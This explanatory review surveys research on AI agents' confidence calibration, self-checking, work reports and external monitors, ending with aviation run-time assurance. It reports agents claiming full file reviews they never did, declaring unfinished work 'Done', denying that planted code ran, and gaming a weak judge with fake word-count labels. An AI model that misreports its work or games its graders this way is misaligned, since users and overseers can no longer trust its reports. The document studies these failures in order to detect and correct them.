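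The tasks are also getting longer. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the length of software and research tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months among recent models. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

Small errors compound over a long task. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will succeed only about 61% of the time. Real agents find and undo some of their mistakes, so multiplying the per-step probabilities doesn't give their actual success rate. Researchers therefore ask the agent to estimate its chance of success and compare the estimate with what happened.

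### Coding agents

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems. A typical solution changes 107 lines of code across four files, and automated tests decide whether it works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks.

A second copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success. This extends P(IK), a model's estimated probability of knowing an answer, from one question to a whole task. Using a separate copy let the researchers control what the estimate was based on:

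- Before the work, the copy could read the task and the existing code but not run anything.
- During the work, it read the record of the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change.
- In another version of the review, its instructions told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The average estimates before and after the work were far above the actual success rates:

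| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The errors leaned toward overconfidence. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

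The estimates were also poor at separating working changes from broken ones. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Estimates made before the work, when the agents had less information, scored slightly higher for all three, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance.

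If the difference is real, it is probably because a finished change looks convincing. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success because it would be hard to know the setting's exact name without an outside reference. After reading the finished code, it found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the change failed.

In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about both their own and each other's changes. GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Leniency towards a model's own work therefore doesn't explain the overconfidence.

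### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one failed task, an agent had added a single line so that a library website would show a new kind of book identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that later code would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the change a 25% chance. With GPT, looking for bugs raised the cost of review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

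A lower ECE doesn't prove that the reviewer found more of the real faults. Any instruction that makes an overconfident model more pessimistic will improve its calibration, even if it lowers every estimate by the same amount. Discrimination improves only if the estimates for broken changes fall further than the estimates for working ones. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects:

| | Fall for working changes | Fall for broken changes | AUROC |
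|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The instruction simply lowered all of GPT's estimates. A mathematical correction to the original estimates worked much better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01, though a reviewer that gave every change an estimate of 35% would do just as well on that measure. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real problems, but the gap between their two columns isn't statistically significant.

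Asking several models for a second opinion helped little. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Taking on work when failure costs money

Overconfidence does most harm when an agent uses its confidence estimates to decide what to attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of small programming contracts. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline. A model that maximizes its average earnings should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. If the model estimates a 70% chance but the real chance is 40%, its estimate implies an average gain of 40 cents, but it will lose an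 average of 20 cents.

Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see how its earlier ones had turned out. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Sonnet became more cautious and declined more work than its stated estimates alone would suggest, but it did not get better at identifying which jobs it could do. Every model still predicted success more than half the time after repeatedly failing half the time.

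The models' choices were otherwise sensible, given their estimates. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models failed at monitoring rather than control, so better estimates would have helped them more than better decision rules.

Barkan and colleagues also collected estimates for 1,140 separate programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Successive Claude models became less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In both experiments the researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning, because a model that reasons could solve the whole task before giving an estimate that was meant to come first.

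### Confidence partway through

An agent that could tell when it was failing could stop early or ask for help. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs, allowed up to 70 tool calls per repair, and asked the models to estimate their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first helped distinguish those tasks from the ones they went on to fail, but it also rose slowly on the failed tasks. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

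Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence instead fell during an attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. They call this "cold feet". The drop was largely uninformative, because confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in the successful ones, by 46 points compared with 38.

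The different set-ups may explain the opposite trends. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to look for signs of confusion in an unfinished record. Neither trend was a reliable warning of failure.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, offer an explanation for why confidence in the middle of a task means so little. They studied five openly available models doing online research, and asked for a confidence with every step. One question was about a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's searches went like this:

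| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Reword the search | 65% |
| 3 | Search for headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Combine the two clues | 55% |
| 5 | Read about Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Check whether his school had a Nobel laureate | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

Confidence was lowest at step 4, the search that produced the right lead. The confidence levels of 70% and 65% at the start were for a line of search that the agent soon abandoned, so they had little to do with the final answer. On this set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such change of direction, and the average number of changes was 8.5.

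Across all models and question sets, the AUROC of stated confidence was about 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the end. Combining stated confidence with other signals, such as token probabilities, did not improve the early predictions. Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated throughout. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, while the models succeeded 31% of the time, and even at the end the ECE was 0.34.

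Confidence was more informative during programming tasks, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a command changes files and so commits the agent to its approach, whereas a search can be abandoned without consequence. Their agents changed direction less often when programming.

One recommendation for research tasks is to let the agent finish and start again if its final confidence is low. In about the same number of steps, this gave more right answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped.

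### When agents check their own work

A coding agent can run tests instead of relying on an impression of its work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined how well this works for ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. They recreated each agent's files as they stood when it first had a complete solution, ran the official tests on them, and compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

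Nearly all the agents checked their work nearly every time. The checks caught 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones. To see what a pass is worth, suppose that 70 of 100 first solutions are wrong:

| | Check finds an error | Check finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 43 | 27 | 70 |
| Right solutions | 3 | 27 | 30 |

About 93% of the alarms are real, but a solution that passes is no more likely to be right than wrong. Both figures are close to what Luo and colleagues measured. The alarms are more reliable than the aircraft monitor's, which were mostly false because faults were rare. Faults are common here, which also makes a pass weak evidence that a solution is right.

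Agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected, but the work they did after their first complete solution still raised their success rates by an average of 25 percentage points.

Errors survive partly because the agent usually has to write its own tests. If it has misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding can enter both the solution and the test, much as a mistake in the A330's specification would have affected both teams of programmers. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in every report the agent stated that it had verified all the requirements.

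Stronger models seem to judge finished work better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks and asked models to pick the attempt most likely to have worked. Picking at random would succeed 42% of the time and perfect judgment 85%. The small Qwen3.5 9B reached 54%, and the much larger GLM-5.2 reached 65%. On one harder task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had worked.

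The same pattern held for estimates the models made before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

### Stages and running time in newer models

Many of the models described so far have since been replaced, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one will perform. Some of the newest models have become better at tracking their progress, but they make a different mistake at the end.

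Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested agents on simulated customer-service cases for a telephone company. The agents had to end each message with a label for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. The researchers compared each label with the actual state of the simulated system. In the middle of a task, only 6% to 12% of the labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct, and most of the wrong ones named a stage the agent had already left. GPT-6 Astra's labels were always correct in the middle of a task, but only 48% were correct once the task was complete.

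Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did better in the middle than at the end. When these three newer models were wrong after completion, they always named an earlier stage. This is safer than reporting completion too early, which may lead an agent to stop with the job undone. GPT-6 Astra had wrapped its labels in extra formatting, so the original checking program could not read any of them. The 48% and 100% come from a second count that removed the formatting.

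Agents are also poor at predicting how long they will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked two models to forecast how many minutes they would need to rebuild a program from scratch. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 and took 85. Both models tended to guess about an hour and a half whatever the task, and Claude's average forecast was closer because its runs happened to take about that long on average. When one task took Claude ten times as long as another, its forecast was typically only about 1.7 times as long.

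The newer models in the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still mostly overestimated how long tasks would take. Their estimates after finishing a task were better but depended on timestamps and other clues in the record. Without those, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. Ordinary software can supply the exact elapsed time, just as it can supply the exact amount of room left in a context window.

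### Robot agents

In a physical task, the world can also change when the agent has done nothing wrong. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as controllers of a robot in a simulated home. The 100 tasks ranged from simple gestures to chores with several parts.

The researchers used fault injection, with 17 kinds of disturbance. For example, a door might not open, the robot might travel only half the requested distance, or an object might fall from its hand. About half of the runs contained at least one disturbance. The model received no error message, so it had to notice the disturbance from its next observation, a picture from the robot's viewpoint and a text record of the robot's condition and the objects in view.

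Before each action, the model reported which requirements of the task it had met so far, whether the last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end. It gave a confidence for each of these three reports. It also made a forecast before starting and a final assessment afterwards.

One task was to find some bread, eat it and then lie down. The robot was holding the bread, but a disturbance made it drop the bread before eating. The model reported progress with 88% confidence, because the robot's hand was empty and it inferred that the robot had eaten the bread. The observation contained enough information to rule this out:

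| Evidence | If the robot had eaten the bread | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Empty | Empty |
| Hunger | Lower | Unchanged |
| Bread | Gone | Visible on the floor |

An empty hand fits both explanations, so it didn't favour either. The other two rows are residuals because the prediction and the observation disagree. The correct report was a setback, because holding the bread was a step towards eating it and the robot had lost the bread. A model that treats the bread as eaten will go on to look for a bed, and a forecast based on that mistake will also be wrong.

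All eight models made mistakes of this kind. They usually recognised real progress, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed, and reported setbacks as progress or no change. In 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports, the robot had acted on the wrong object. In one case, a robot that was supposed to eat bread ate an aubergine, and the model reported progress with 96% confidence. GPT-6.1 Terra more often chose the right object but overlooked an unmet condition, such as a door that had to be closed first.

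These errors grew over the course of a run. In the last third, the models overestimated how much of the task they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Progress is easy to judge at the start, when almost nothing is done, but later the model has to track which conditions it has met and whether they still hold.

Forecasts of the final result improved over the same period. The models began by expecting nearly complete success and lowered their forecasts as fewer steps remained, though they were still too optimistic at the end. But when a model revised its forecast alongside a false report of progress, its predicted completion rose by an average of 31 points and its forecast accuracy fell by 27 points.

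### Correcting a robot's confidence afterwards

Although the models were overconfident, their confidence still contained useful information about which reports were wrong. Yang and colleagues corrected it with a formula fitted separately to each model and each type of report:

log-odds of corrected confidence = a × log-odds of stated confidence + b

The log-odds of a probability q is the natural logarithm of q ÷ (1 − q). With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, a stated confidence of 90% becomes about 52%, and 60% becomes about 31%. The researchers chose a and b on some tasks and tested them on others. These are the ranges across the eight models:

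| Report | AUROC | ECE as stated | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before starting | 0.72–0.87 | 0.14–0.55 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Requirements met so far | 0.63–0.93 | 0.05–0.23 | 0.04–0.09 |
| Effect of the last action | 0.53–0.83 | 0.06–0.30 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Forecast during the task | 0.72–0.81 | 0.09–0.45 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Assessment afterwards | 0.69–0.86 | 0.09–0.35 | 0.09–0.14 |

The correction reduced ECE for every model and every type of report. The most dramatic drop was in Gemini's reports on the last action, from 0.20 to 0.0003, because the correction moved all its confidence scores into a narrow band around its average accuracy. Gemini's AUROC for these reports was only 0.53, so the corrected scores accurately reflect how often it is wrong but give almost no help in finding the mistakes. GPT-6.1 Terra, with an AUROC of 0.83, would be much more useful for deciding when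 the robot should look again.

### Training on the outcome

A correction can rescale the information in a model's confidence, but only training can add to it. Earlier methods, such as the calibration rewards of Damani and colleagues, trained a model's confidence in a single answer. That doesn't carry over easily to the steps of a long task, because several different actions may all be reasonable and none is simply "correct". Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore trained agents to predict how the whole attempt would end:

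confidence at step t = probability of eventual success, given everything that has happened up to step t

During training, the agent attempted each task six times and stated a confidence with every action. When an attempt ended, every step in it received the same label, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The main reward for confidence at each step was the same squared-error rule as for single answers, with the final outcome in place of the answer:

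reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

An agent again does best by stating its true probability of success. A separate reward for completing the task removed any gain from failing on purpose.

Pooling every step from every attempt into one AUROC can be misleading, because an agent can score well without being able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Suppose an agent tries an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then tries a hard task ten times and succeeds once. It always states 90% confidence on the easy task and 10% on the hard one. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each task is only 0.5, because the agent states the same confidence for the attempts that succeed and the ones that fail.

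Pooling also raises an agent's score if its confidence just tracks how long an attempt has run. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of attempts, but those attempts contained only about 6% of the steps, because failed attempts ran for much longer. A formula that lowers its confidence at every step would therefore score well. On recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.68 for the trained agent. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the trained agent still scored 0.63, up from 0.53 before training.

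He then trained agents on live attempts and compared only the first three steps, which removes most of the advantage of counting. He tried four versions of the reward:

| ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps, all tasks pooled | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
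| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56%–66% |

Much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning that success was rare, which lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The gain in AUROC came from recognising hard tasks sooner. The agent did not become measurably better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. It could therefore help a user decide which tasks to hand over, but would help much less in deciding whether to stop a task already under way. Training did not reduce its success rate.

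On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, AUROC for attempts at the same game rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full length of an attempt.

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, so they show that the method can work but not how well a current model would do. Some current models rank tasks well without this training. In EmbodiedMonitor, the robot forecasts made before starting a task had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87. But each model attempted each task only once, and the tasks ranged from gestures to long chores, so these scores may mean only that the models can tell a hard task from an easy one.

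## Reporting errors and acting on self-knowledge

An agent can have accurate information about its own work and still leave it out of its report. It can also report a problem correctly and then continue as if nothing were wrong. Tests that measure only an agent's confidence don't detect either failure.

### Tasks reported as complete

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher emailed an agent called Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so, with her approval, it reset its email program instead and reported that the password was gone. The reset had erased only Ash's local setup, so Ash lost access to email, but its owner could still see the message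 on the provider's website.

That study looked for possible failures but did not measure how often they happen. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have reviewed more than they did. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and checked the tool-call records to see which files each agent had read. Every set fitted in the model's context window, and a file counted as read if the agent had read a single line. Even so, agents read every file in only 32% of 1,140 runs. In the remaining 774 runs, agents admitted the gap in 20% of reports, did not mention it in 28% and claimed a complete review in 53%.

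Models differed in how they misled. These are results for four of them, each with 100 runs:

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok rarely made a false claim about how much it had reviewed, but only because most of its reports left this out. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

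False reports are also common in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also found that 69% of 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem overstated success.

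Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a new version of a website was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the old version. In the median case, resolving the problem took three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, though a tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

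Even an agent that checks its work can report a repair that didn't last. In a test described in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault as fixed in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had tested the database just before the fault came back. A second test a few seconds later would probably have exposed the problem.

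Other reports mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested how well the same observer could answer questions about a task using either the agent's reports or the full record. Across 37 tasks, the observer did 40.7 percentage points worse with the reports. Asking the agent directly revealed far more than its routine reports did, so a user who needs to know about failed attempts or workarounds should ask about them specifically.

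Developers have begun to publish their own figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists overstated success among the problems it found in coding work.

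Published figures show progress on some kinds of report. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's card as showing that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of the 53 runs where it had missed a file. The two tests count different things, so a low rate on one kind of report is weak evidence about another. New models also do not always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

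### Training a model to admit its faults

When training rewards only correct answers, how often a model admits its wrong ones depends largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained 20 copies of it on the same arithmetic puzzles. The copies solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, the researchers changed only details of the computation that affect how numbers are rounded, and the admission rate varied between 19% and 85%.

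A developer therefore can't assume that a retrained model will report failures as its predecessor did. Giving a model better information about a failure doesn't necessarily make its reports more consistent. Inserting a paragraph break where a report would normally begin made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Also adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong didn't make them any more consistent than the break alone had.

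Another approach is to reward the admission itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method with two separate rewards:

1. The model answers a request, and a judge scores the answer as usual.
2. A further instruction asks for a "confession". The model lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did each of those things, and notes anything it was unsure about.
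3. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. The confession's score has no effect on the answer's score, so a model that cheated loses nothing by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations.

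Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way for a model to earn the reward for its confession, even though the judge of the confession can be fooled too. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge of the solution. Training will favour the trick. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but the model can easily prove that it used a trick by pointing to it. If the judge of the confession accepts that proof more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a false one.

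In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI asked a model for text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and graded it with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of its failures.

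The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to explain. The judge has no answer key, so it rewards whatever it finds convincing. Suppose it would notice that a subtle fault had been left out 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a true admission of that fault and mark it down 5% of the time. The model would then score better by leaving the fault out and admitting a minor one instead.

A model can also get a judge's approval by confessing too much. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5% of theirs. When faults are rare, most of the Llama model's confessions would be false, and its users would soon learn to ignore them.

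It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. Barak and colleagues found that training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, it became more likely to state plainly that it had failed, whereas before it might have said it was unsure. The model could make that change by reporting more thoroughly, without becoming more honest. On a test of whether models deliberately underperform, the trained model appeared to confess less, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers but not why it gave them.

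Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected. Confession training can therefore improve how a model reports the faults it detects, but it won't supply information the model lacks.

The training might also affect the model's ordinary work, because the same network produces both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to the network to report honestly. The add-on is switched on only for the report, so training it can't change the model's ordinary work.

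### Choosing a response

A report helps only if somebody reads it in time. Often the system itself has to respond, and Ji and colleagues list actions that a monitoring signal could trigger, including trying again, looking up evidence and declining to answer. The right choice depends on the fault:

| Response | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The available information can't settle the question | Some lost answers would have been right |
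| Ask | The user's request has more than one meaning | Interruptions |
| Retry | The mistake varies between attempts | More computation, and no help with a repeated mistake |
| Check | Something outside the model can confirm the result | Time, and false reassurance if the check is incomplete |
| Hand over | The task is beyond the system's ability or authority | A person's time |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a medical AI system should say "I don't know" and refer the case to a clinician when evidence conflicts, important facts about the patient are missing, or the question falls outside its scope.

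Agents often detect a problem without making any such response. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes a trap in which a file has the same name as a software component, so the computer runs the file instead. In 62 trials where the planted code ran, agents expressed awareness of the risk in 74%, though sometimes only after the code had run. They mentioned the risk in only 13 of their final reports (21%), and three of those reports denied that the code had run.

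An agent may also lack the authority to act. In an exercise described in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a lead agent responding to a cyberattack isolated the wrong computer. A second agent identified the right one and asked the lead to isolate it. The lead said it could not authorise the change and told the second agent to record the disagreement, so the compromised computer stayed connected. Shapira and colleagues observed a related weakness in their agents, which could carry out parts of a task but could not reliably recognise when to hand it back to their owner.

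Ordinary software can make the response automatic. A simple rule is to call for a review whenever:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, the rule is to review whenever the chance of error is above 5%. A poorly calibrated agent that is right 80% of the time but states 97% confidence will skip every review, and its errors will cost an average of $40 per task.

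Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask for Help*, set the threshold from past results instead of trusting the model's probabilities. Their robot's language model gives a probability to each of several possible next actions. Suppose that in 85% of earlier tasks the right action received a probability of at least 20%. In a new task, the software keeps every action that reaches 20%. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave, the model might give 55% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one. Both are above 20%, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

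This method keeps the right action on the list in about 85% of new tasks, even if the model is badly calibrated, because poor calibration leaves more actions on the list and the robot requests help more often. The guarantee holds on average and assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones. The robots needed 10% to 24% less help than with other methods. Acting on a signal can also prevent some successes. Lin and colleagues stopped agents that had declared their tasks impossible, and a few of those runs would have succeeded.

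### Self-checks and separate monitors

A model that checks itself needs less compute than an outside monitor, because it has already processed the task, and it may also have more information. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on the internal activity behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They had not yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate, and other experiments have found this kind of access unreliable. In Barak and colleagues' preliminary comparison, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning often did better than one that read its confession.

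The disadvantage is that whatever caused the error can also affect the check. A separate monitor avoids some of this, especially if it compares the report with a record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into individual claims and looks for evidence of each in the log of the agent's work. They compared it with a plain request to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find false claims in the report. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

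| | False claims caught, out of 484 | Accurate claims flagged, out of 1,872 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 289 | 78 |
| Detector | 421 | 42 |

Both versions used the same model and the same records, so the improvement came from the instructions about what to compare, which drew on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already catalogued. Some of the remaining false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, even though the installation normally creates it.

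A monitor that relies on the agent's account is easier to mislead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that use simulated phone apps. Among agents that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Language model judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done. Much simpler programs, including one based on word frequencies, reliably detected the false claims when trained and used on the same set of tasks.

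Different models can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kaddour and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three models that agreed in most of their forecasts about coding tasks and were usually wrong.

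Human programmers have the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent. Such common-mode failures limit the value of any second opinion from a person or a model.

Using different evidence makes a monitor more independent. In the test with the recurring database fault, *Incident-Arena* checked the database itself, and these checks rejected all 11 false reports of a repair. Another language model reading the same reports could not have detected that the fault had returned.

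### How aviation contains learned components

Aircraft engineers face this problem when they want to use a neural network that they can't fully verify. A network that steers by camera, for instance, could receive more different images than anyone could test. One answer is run-time assurance, in which a simple program that engineers can verify watches the complex one and takes control away from it when necessary. The arrangement has four parts:

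- a complex function, such as a neural network that steers the aircraft
- a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is still within safe limits
- a simple backup that can keep it safe
- a switch that passes control to the backup

Lui Sha (2001) set out the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His examples included the Boeing 777, which backs up its advanced flight controller with a simpler one based on the well-tested control rules of the 747. ASTM International published a standard for the approach, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

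In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) applied the 2017 standard to a neural network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. They surrounded the network with several different monitors and showed that the system stayed safe even when the network was defective. Such a monitor only has to check whether the aircraft is getting too close to a limit, so it can work without diagnosing the network's error.

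The monitor must act while the backup still has time to work. Suppose that an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is:

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres

If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the aircraft travels another 5 metres, so the switch must happen at least 30 metres from an obstacle. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary stops. The monitor also needs a source of information other than the network's camera, or one dirty lens could disable both. The method depends on a safe fallback, which is easier to provide on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop, than in the air.

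In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In it, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component performs as promised, monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions, and alert users when they don't. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

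Since 2019, a joint group from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting a matching industry standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that learn before they enter service from those that continue to learn while in use. EASA's concept paper covers only the first kind, so a component that retrained itself in flight would fall outside it.
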